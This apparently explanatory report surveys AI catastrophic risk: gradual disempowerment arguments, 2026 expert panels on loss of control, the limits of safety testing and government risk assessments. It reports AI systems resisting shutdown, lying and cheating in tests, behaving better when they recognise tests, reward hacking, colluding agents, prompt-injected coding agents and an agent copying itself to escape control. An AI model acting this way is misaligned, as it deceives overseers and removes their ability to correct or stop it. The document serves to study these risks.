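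For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules. For accumulative risks, she wants regulators in many sectors to share data and watch for combined effects. Under this approach, research on surveillance or job losses would also help prevent catastrophe, so it need not compete with work on existential risk.

She also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread worldwide, but not that it would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

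### Voters, protesters and owners

Voters are the obvious safeguard against gradual disempowerment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could then redistribute the gains, especially to people who lose their jobs. The treatment of pensioners supports this view. Most no longer earn wages, but democratic governments look after them because they vote. But pensioners paid taxes for decades and have relatives who still do, so their treatment doesn't show what a government would do with a whole population it no longer needed.

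Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend and write laws, which could become too complex for citizens to follow. Ministers already depend on civil servants in much the same way. Relying on AI would differ most from this if nobody outside the system understood enough to challenge its advice.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. They describe feedback loops that only make matters worse, but in real societies harm also provokes resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters striking in 2023 demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Countries also differ. The European Union's social protections may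 absorb job losses better than America's, and China's government can control how AI spreads.

This makes a smooth slide to the same outcome everywhere look unlikely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may also become weaker than rivals that don't. There are some early signs of a political response. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax falls far short of sharing out the gains of an automated economy.

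The hardest objection to answer is that people would still own the capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that the income would then go to these owners, whose spending would still determine what businesses produce and which kinds of culture flourish. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. The owners could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and all of them would have a strong reason to cooperate before they lost control.

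The notes conclude that the likely result is extreme concentration of power, with most people losing influence and a few keeping it. They offer a personal guess that everyone losing power, even though AI reliably does what people want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that owning capital does not guarantee keeping power during rapid change, since England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution. Because those entrepreneurs were also human, the example shows that today's owners could lose their position but doesn't show that all humans could.

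A better reply comes from *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, which questions whom a loyal AI would be loyal to. The most capable systems will probably come from large companies or governments and serve their aims, which years of relying on weaker AI may already have changed. An ordinary user might therefore not get an adviser devoted to her interests. This reply works well for ordinary users but less well for a president or chief executive, who could order an adviser built to different instructions.

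The post also criticizes a "shell game" in how people respond to the argument. Told that workers will lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. Told that the state may lose interest in doing so, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. Each answer relies on a safeguard that the same loss of human usefulness would weaken. This is a fair criticism of anyone who examines one institution at a time, but weakened safeguards may still be strong enough. The argument holds only if they all fail, and nobody has estimated how likely that is.

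*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to make the most convincing case for the opposite side. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Owners who insist on truthful AI fall behind, and others adopt beliefs that justify whatever makes money, including the belief that AI deserves a growing share of resources. The notes call this case more convincing than expected, but it depends on AI being slightly untruthful or unfaithful, a problem that millions of AI researchers might have fixed by then.

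### Whether there would be time to respond

A slow problem should be easier to fix than a sudden one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work until later, when people will understand the danger better and have more powerful AI to help. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that the institutions people would use to respond may be among the first to weaken.

Slow progress in AI can also have sudden effects. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses a mathematical model of firms to show that steady progress can displace workers in two ways. The human share of the work can shrink gradually if people and AI work in the same firms. But if each firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can drive all the firms that use people out of business at once.

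For example, suppose human firms make a product for $10, while machine firms make it for $12 at first and for 50 cents less each year. The human firms keep every customer for three years, but by the fifth year they have none. Real customers would switch more slowly, but an official who watched only employment would see nothing wrong until it was nearly too late.

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue progressively and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a company or country that ignores them can earn more. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

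### A claim about AI or about inequality?

If the owners keep control, gradual disempowerment is mainly an extreme form of inequality caused by AI. For someone with no savings, it would make little difference at first whether power had gone to a few billionaires or to software. The remedies differ, however. A government could address concentrated ownership by giving every citizen shares in the AI companies. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those shares would protect citizens only as long as the state enforced their rights, and the state would have less reason to do so once it no longer needed its citizens.

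The disagreement is therefore largely about whether legal rights survive when the people who hold them have little to bargain with. Many countries protect the rights of disabled people who can't work, but American governments broke treaties with Indigenous nations once they no longer needed those nations as allies. In both cases, other people held the power, and conscience or votes could influence them. The inequality reading seems more plausible for the next few decades, because it doesn't depend on the most powerful people losing control as well.

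### Testing the argument

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is hard to refute because it fits both good and bad news. They say that people could lose influence during an economic boom, so prosperity would not count against it. Higher wages wouldn't either, because a simplified model in their paper has wages rising at first and then collapsing before automation is complete.

Parts of the argument are testable, though. The paper suggests tracking the share of income that goes to workers, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular culture that people create, but it gives no thresholds at which these figures would become alarming. The political step could also be tested. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 40% in several democracies and governments still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

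It would be harder to show that a loss was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, which depends on value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. Even a very low score would describe only the present, and disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. By this standard, handing decisions to AI is harmless as long as people can change its goals or take the decisions back.

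*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure anything related, though it looks at individuals. The four researchers used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Losing a skill didn't count by itself, so a driver who can't navigate without GPS is not disempowered in this sense.

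Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and some users later regretted sending messages it had drafted. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the mix of users who send ratings may have changed.

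Users also gave a thumbs-up to these conversations more often than to others, which suggests that a company competing for customers has a reason to build an assistant that takes over their decisions. But letting AI write a love letter doesn't reduce a person's influence over the government. The study measures the potential for harm in single conversations, which the paper distinguishes from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

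Formal models mostly address the economic part of the argument. In a standard model of production, if markets pay people and machines according to what they add to output, human workers' share of income is aL^ρ ÷ (aL^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ). L is the amount of human work, M is the amount of AI work, a is the weight of human work in production, and ρ measures how easily AI can replace people. With a = 0.6 and L = M = 1, workers receive 60% of income.

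If the amount of AI work grows a hundredfold, the workers' share falls to 13% when AI replaces people fairly easily (ρ = 0.5) but rises to 99% when production needs both (ρ = −1). *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) compares several production models and likewise finds that AI displaces workers faster where it substitutes for them easily, though diminishing returns limit its dominance. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument depends on their assumption that AI will eventually be able to replace people in almost all mental work.

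*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models what governments could do about a falling share. It compares policies for when AI is only a tool, when it automates some essential tasks and when it automates all of them. Such a model can show which policy would reduce inequality most, but not whether a government that no longer needed its citizens' work would adopt any of them.

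## What three expert panels say about losing control of AI

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Three expert panels that reported in 2026 also considered systems that don't follow their owners' instructions. One panel worked for the governments that attended Britain's AI summit in 2023, another for the United Nations, and the third for the medical journal *The Lancet*.

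The first two panels overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, chairs the first panel and co-chairs the second. The second also cites the first on several points, including the evidence dilemma.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with contributions from over 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content. That gave them more freedom than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose report summaries governments approve line by line. However, no government has committed itself to the AI report's conclusions.

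Their definition of loss of control has changed slightly. The 2025 edition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), described AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps similar words in its summary, but its full definition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

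Suppose copies of a harmful system were running in data centres across a continent, and governments could stop it by switching off every data centre for a week. They would have a clear path back to control, but hospitals and banks would lose their computers too. The newer wording includes this case, and the older wording arguably doesn't. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds an emergency-response framework on the distinction between recovery that is "extremely costly" and recovery that is "impossible". Governments can plan for the first, for example by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, but only prevention helps with the second. Even a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction.

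The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition, in which humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this could apply to any downloadable model, because the company that released it can't switch off the copies. The person running a copy may still be able to direct it, so it would not be outside "anyone's" control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough for widespread use, in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. Two experts who disagree about the likelihood of loss of control may therefore be thinking of different events.

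### Capability, tendency and opportunity

According to the panel, loss of control would require an AI system to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the chance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a separate review of research needs, lists what testers can look for early, including a system's ability to copy itself without help, resist shutdown and improve the software that connects a model to its tools. Deception, long-range planning and hacking would also help a system escape control.

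Tendency means how often a system uses such abilities, and why. A model could acquire a harmful tendency by accident in training, or a person could supply one by deliberately releasing an AI agent with instructions to spread. The *Playbook* focuses on the third condition, opportunity, which depends on where people use a system, which tools they connect to it and what they permit it to do.

For example, a company might let an AI agent manage its servers overnight. The agent might be able to copy itself to a rented computer abroad but never try. Or it might try and fail because the company has blocked outside connections. If the agent has the ability and tendency to copy itself, and an open connection, switching off the company's own servers may no longer stop it. The agent would still need much more to survive, since somebody has to pay for the rented computer and its owner can unplug it.

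Restricting a model's access is attractive because a company can do it today, without understanding how the model works inside. But the protection may weaken as models improve, since a system that is good at hacking can obtain permissions that nobody gave it. Companies also have a commercial reason to grant more access, because an agent that must ask for approval before every step saves little work.

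In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomy. It also reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations. This somewhat weakens the reassurance, because if models can exploit the tests developers use to judge capabilities, a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

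Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The January 2025 edition recorded that some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. The 2026 edition still records wide disagreement. People can also reach the same low estimate for different reasons. One engineer may think the necessary abilities are decades away, while another expects them soon but trusts developers to train obedient systems. If AI gets better at hacking, that should worry the first engineer but leave the second's opinion unchanged, so a single piece of evidence is unlikely to settle the dispute.

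### The UN panel and the missing guarantee

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's 40 members, who include people from the United States, China and Russia, serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They present their *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, as a broad consensus, though no member had to endorse every point. They write that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and that evidence of actual violations is accumulating.

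Taken literally, this claim is modest, since nobody has a scientific guarantee that a bus driver will follow instructions either. Bus companies manage because they can supervise drivers, one driver can do only limited damage, and long experience shows how often drivers fail. More importantly, the panel finds that AI lacks comparable safeguards. It reports that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems don't exist yet, and that current oversight can't reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions.

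As evidence, the panel cites laboratory tests in which some AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Its source for lying and cheating to avoid shutdown is a 2024 survey, which is older than the agents the panel is most concerned about. It also cites a test in which attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents read. The agents ran the attackers' malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

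That is good evidence that agents don't reliably follow their owners' instructions, but it isn't loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because the attacker has control. The laboratory findings are closer to the definition, since the system acts against everyone's instructions, but the testers could still end the experiment. Most of the panel's evidence therefore shows that safeguards have weaknesses, but not how often those weaknesses would lead to a disaster.

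According to the United Nations panel, having a person review an AI agent's work at the end of a process, or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. Regulators also have no agreed way to measure whether the reviewer could intervene in time or reverse what the agent had done. Oversight gets harder when agents direct other agents. Agents that behave well separately may work against one another or collude, and testing them one at a time won't reveal this.

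The panel also describes a sharp rise in AI hacking ability after the Safety Report appeared. In spring 2026, advanced models found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A model also used publicly known flaws to write programs that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. The best score on a test of reproducing known flaws in real software rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

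These results show that one of the relevant abilities changed considerably within months, and that permissions are a weaker barrier than they were. They don't overturn the February conclusion, because the models were looking for flaws at people's request, and an escaped system would also need computing power and a way to stay hidden.

### How soon the UN panel expects trouble

The UN panel gives no date for loss of control. It describes what AI may look like in the short, medium and long term, with early agents in the short term and self-improving ones in the long term, without attaching years to them. It reports that the risk grows as people give systems more freedom to act, which they are already doing. The World Economic Forum ranks AI 30th over a two-year period, but the panel's account implies that the problem at least begins sooner than that ranking suggests.

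According to the report, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued for two years, a system that can now do a one-day task could handle one of about 11 days at the slower rate (2^(24÷7)) or 64 days at the faster rate (2^(24÷4)). This almost sixfold difference may be one reason the panel avoided dates. Longer tasks aren't necessarily more dangerous, but an agent that works unsupervised for weeks has more opportunity to do something its owner doesn't notice.

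Using AI to develop AI could shorten the timetable. The panel cites a report that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code. In older tests, AI agents outperformed human researchers on AI research tasks lasting up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a minimum of what AI can do now, because models have improved since. It warns that a feedback loop could make loss of control more likely by producing systems that outsmart the people overseeing them.

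The General Assembly limited the panel to civilian uses of AI, so the panel's report can't support or contradict the Forum's scenario of a war that starts with a misread missile test. Yet armed forces are among the organisations with the most reason to give machines the power to act quickly.

### How the Lancet Commission came to warn of extinction

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health set out to find the dangers that could cause the greatest loss of health worldwide between 2025 and 2100. It therefore had to compare AI with smoking and air pollution when choosing which threats to include. The commission measured losses in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

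The commission's researchers considered hundreds of possible threats and selected 17. According to Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), they chose threats that could do great harm, that they had data to model and that governments could do something about. Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026) reports that the commission forecast that each would cause the loss of at least a billion disability-adjusted life years by 2100, about twice the loss from Covid-19. The commission found that two threats, nuclear war and malicious use of AI, could also cause human extinction this century.

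The commission had no past cases from which to estimate the risk of extinction, so it relied on expert opinion and a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament included 89 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 specialists. Both groups put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at a few percent or less, and the commission called the risk "non-zero". It left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because it considered them too unlikely before 2100, though the chance of an asteroid strike is also non-zero. Including AI therefore depended on the commission's judgement of how likely a risk must be to make the list.

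The forecasts were also four years old when the commission published its report in October 2026. They predate the release of ChatGPT, and much evidence about AI has appeared since. Some forecasters would probably answer differently now, though the tournament can't show whether their estimates would be higher or lower. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the commission acknowledged its conclusion about catastrophe was "tenuous".

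The commission put the potential loss from malicious AI at 10.4 billion DALYs by 2100, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*. That is far less than extinction would cause. If 8 billion people died with an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. The commission's figure is probably an average of a small chance of an enormous loss and a large chance of little or none.

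This makes it difficult to compare AI with other threats. CNN reports that the estimated loss from AI is about the same as for natural pandemics or obesity. Obesity already causes measurable harm and will almost certainly continue to, while the loss from AI will most likely be either far below or far above 10.4 billion. Neither the totals nor the UN survey's importance scores show that difference. *The Lancet*'s editors said that the commission did not aim to rank the threats. CNN describes the AI estimate as theoretical because no malicious use of AI has yet caused a global disaster.

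### Loss of control under another name

The commission includes loss of control in its category of "malicious use". Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's list of dangers, which starts with biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons and ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks. "The final pathway is loss of control", the commission writes, meaning a highly capable AI with goals that conflict with human ones. Such a system might try to disempower or eliminate people as a step towards some other goal, especially if it had access to financial networks or infrastructure.

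Malicious use is an odd category for loss of control, which can happen without anyone intending harm. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes loss of control as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. The tournament's estimates don't separate loss of control from misuse either, because they cover extinction caused by AI whether or not anyone misused it. Some of the risk that the commission classes as malicious use is therefore probably the loss of control that the forecasters fear.

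The label matters because policymakers may read little else. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* gives biological weapons as its only example of the AI threat. A government worried about biological weapons might screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict who can use the most capable models. Both measures make sense, but neither would stop an AI system that its developer had trained badly.

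DALYs also leave out part of what people fear about AI. If a population stayed healthy and well fed but lost all influence over its government, DALYs would record no loss. The commission's method can detect the slow disempowerment of humanity only if it eventually makes people ill or kills them.

### Why passing a test doesn't settle the matter

Testing an AI agent is less informative than testing a crane. An inspector can load a crane with more weight than it will ever lift in use, and the crane works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. But users give AI agents tasks that no tester thought of, and some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

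Even a fair test can miss rare failures. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a violation, we can be 95% confident that it breaks the rules in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar tasks. The standard approximation for this limit is three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a day could break the rules 300 times daily. Most of the violations might be trivial, but the test can't rule out a serious one. It also provides little evidence about tasks that differ from those in the test.

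Test results can be misleading if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks a safety rule in 2% of the situations it doesn't identify as tests. Testers would find violations in only 0.2% of their trials. In ordinary use, where nothing would suggest a test, the rate would be about 2%. This can happen without the model having a secret plan, because developers reward good behaviour in training situations that look like tests, and a model can learn to behave well mainly in those situations.

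Testers often examine only the model, but the United Nations panel argues that they should evaluate the whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users. A model that is harmless in a chat window may become dangerous once a company connects it to a payment system. People who download an open model can also retrain it and remove its safeguards, so a test of the original doesn't cover the altered versions.

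Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. It notes that some developers now hold back models that exceed certain risk limits, but they set those limits themselves, and nobody outside verifies them in a standard way.

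The panel sees some promise in methods that use more than a model's behaviour. Researchers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though this helps only if the text reflects what produced the answer. They can also train a second program to detect dishonesty from activity inside the model, but outside evaluators need more access than companies usually give. Monitoring after release would catch failures that testers missed. This is a good solution for common, minor failures, but it would help little with a first failure that nobody could undo.

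### From today's models to stronger ones

Even a flawless test of current models wouldn't show how their successors will behave. But there is reason to expect some continuity, because developers train new models by broadly similar methods. A system with almost any goal also has some reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell's worry about slightly wrong goals relies on this logic, which doesn't depend on a particular generation of models.

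When tests reveal violations, developers train the model to avoid them. A stronger model may also understand better what its user wants and make fewer of the mistakes that look like disobedience. But it may also be better at hiding a harmful tendency, so fewer violations in tests could mean either that the model is safer or that the tests no longer detect the tendency.

Bad results from weak models are therefore somewhat better evidence about later models than good results are. If a weak model deceives its testers, researchers know that ordinary training can produce deception, and they have a reason to look for it in later models. If a weak model never tries to copy itself to another computer, it may simply be unable to, in which case its good record is no evidence of how a model with that ability would behave.

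### The objection that the models are only playing a part

Some researchers doubt that staged tests reveal a real tendency. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that refuse to let anyone switch them off. When a tester describes an AI system that faces shutdown and has a convenient way to prevent it, the model may just continue the story. Unclear instructions could also explain the results. A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown may put the task first because nobody told it which instruction mattered more.

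In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and used too few controls. The comparison is a warning about research methods, and it leaves open whether AI systems scheme.

The usual reply is that the reason for an action matters less than its effects. A model that is playing a rogue machine can still cause a blackout if it has access to a power station. Unclear and conflicting orders are also common in workplaces, so a system that is safe only with perfect instructions isn't safe enough to run anything important.

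This reply is convincing for accidents but less so for loss of control. A badly written instruction may be enough to cause one harmful act. To stay beyond human control, a system would probably have to pursue the same aim for weeks, in many situations and against people trying to stop it, so a role that the model drops when the conversation changes would not be enough. The most useful experiments would therefore test whether the behaviour continues under clear instructions and in different settings. If it disappeared once the instructions plainly put shutdown first, confusion would be the better explanation. If it continued across very different settings, the theory that the model was acting out one familiar story would be much weaker.

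### The evidence dilemma

If governments wait for strong evidence that AI systems can escape control, they may get it too late to act on, but if they act now, they may choose the wrong remedy. The United Nations panel calls this the evidence dilemma and considers it "serious but not insurmountable".

Evidence about what AI can do quickly goes out of date. According to the panel's own report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A law based on what models could do in early 2025 would soon have needed revision.

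Acting early also has drawbacks. A rule against an outdated danger can take up the time of the few experts available, and delay can deprive people of useful products. How much they lose depends on how narrowly legislators write the rule. One of the panel's best examples of AI's benefits is a program that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It does a single job, so a rule that covered only highly autonomous agents wouldn't affect it.

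Advocates of early action point out that even a small reduction in a very large risk can be worth a lot. If a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, a safety rule costing $10 billion a year would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of disaster by one in 10,000 ($100 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $10 billion). No experiment could measure a change that small, so a government that insisted on measuring it first would never adopt the rule.

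However, the same calculation can justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined disaster that is big enough. To make a good case, advocates also have to explain how the disaster would happen and why their rule would interrupt it. The three conditions for loss of control help them do this. For example, a rule that keeps AI agents away from the controls of a power grid removes an opportunity, and engineers can check that it does so without first agreeing on how likely the agents are to misbehave.

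Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. For example, they might require outside approval for any model that can copy itself to new computers and keep running there without help. This would shorten the delay between worrying evidence and a response, and it would put little burden on developers if no such evidence appeared. It would work only if governments learned of the evidence and could judge it. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models.

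## How governments assess the risk: the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

The United States, Britain and the European Union have more expertise in advanced AI than most governments, and they assess its dangers in different ways. Researchers working for the US government compared AI with other possible catastrophes but declined to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. British officials treat AI as a slow-building risk, separate from the emergencies they score. The EU requires the companies that build the most capable models to assess the risks themselves.

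### A comparison required by Congress

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or wipe out humanity in the next 30 years. The agencies turned to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government on security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the six hazards named in the Act. It reviews unclassified research and makes no forecasts of its own.

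| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Pandemics | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
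| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcanoes | About one eruption in 15,000 years | Clear record of past eruptions |
| Asteroids about 3 km wide | About one impact in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations |

The figures are most precise for the hazards that are least likely to occur soon. If supervolcanoes erupt once every 15,000 years on average, the chance of an eruption within the Act's 30-year period is about 0.2% (30 ÷ 15,000). Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because there is no past rate of AI catastrophes. More research might not produce a precise estimate, since estimates for nuclear war still vary enormously after decades of study.

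Willis and colleagues considered asking experts for probabilities but thought this would probably not work for very new or poorly understood risks. They also argued that ranking such different hazards by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead they described how each disaster might unfold, which shows where somebody could intervene. They warn that low confidence means the current understanding could easily change, not that the risk is unlikely.

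According to the assessment, AI differs from the other five hazards because it does no physical damage directly. It makes other dangers worse, either because someone uses it to cause a catastrophe or because it influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals. In one example of the second problem, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by having a human observer reward success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to have grabbed it.

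Treating AI as an amplifier of other risks makes sense, but it complicates calculating the total risk. If AI raised the chance of an engineered pandemic from 1% to 2%, the extra percentage point could count as AI risk or as pandemic risk. The AI and pandemic planners might both include it, which would make the total too high, or each might leave it to the other, so that nobody prepares for it.

The RAND researchers found no compelling evidence that AI could take power from humans within 30 years, and considered the likelihood over a century unknowable. They also found too little evidence that AI's effect on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years. But the relevant systems were so new in 2024 that there would have been little evidence even if the danger were real. The expert panels of 2026 had more evidence, though still no case of a model permanently escaping control.

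The assessment is less clear about the next ten years. One table lists the risk from AI as "increasing", but according to the accompanying text, the uncertainty is too large to judge the change with any confidence. The two statements are compatible if the researchers expect the risk to grow but don't know by how much. Someone who read only the table would draw a firmer conclusion than the text supports.

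The assessment offers almost nothing on AI to FEMA, whose main job is to prepare for disasters and help people recover from them. For each of the other five hazards, Willis and colleagues list ways to limit the damage and to recover. For a supervolcano, these include even untested ideas, such as containing the ash with tents in the stratosphere. They list no way to limit the damage from an AI catastrophe, and they call recovery "not applicable" because such a catastrophe could happen in too many undefined ways. This seems too pessimistic. Hospitals, water companies and banks that can work for a week without networked computers would cope better with many AI disasters and with ordinary cyberattacks.

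### Whether AI could kill everyone

A second RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examined the narrower question of whether an AI system could succeed if it tried to kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It then tried to disprove this hypothesis with three scenarios.

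The first was nuclear war. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease was a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, far more than the few thousand survivors who could eventually rebuild the population. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

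The third scenario was climate change. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable, because they trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. The AI system would have to organise the production of these gases without international monitors noticing.

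In all three scenarios, the AI system would have to adopt human extinction as a goal, gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep running after the people who maintained its power supply were dead. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to achieve, though not impossible, and couldn't happen by accident. But it thought someone could plausibly build an AI system capable of all four, perhaps unintentionally.

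The study therefore weakens the idea that a sufficiently clever machine could easily kill everyone, but it doesn't show that human extinction is unlikely. The hypothesis also set a demanding test, because a scenario could be quite dangerous without being a conclusive threat.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that a superintelligent system needn't limit itself to three methods that humans already know. Its better argument is that an attacker can take control without killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI system that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

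The Dutch example leaves out the German troops who were already in the country. An AI system would need something to take their place, such as robots or human followers, so RAND's condition about physical control still applies. But the last condition matters much less, because people under the system's control could keep its power stations running for decades, as conquered populations have often worked for their conquerors. RAND's study is about extinction, and a government should worry about losing control well before that point.

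Vermeer opposes stopping AI development because, he argues, people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain danger. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone. The recommendations also show why a detailed scenario helps. The 2024 assessment described AI disasters as too undefined to plan a recovery from, but once the later team had specified a chemical and a quantity, it could identify something for inspectors to look for.

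### How Britain scores an emergency

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, which describes an earlier edition, officials estimate the percentage chance that each risk's "reasonable worst-case scenario" will occur at least once in a set period and assess its impact in seven categories. They plot the results on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact.

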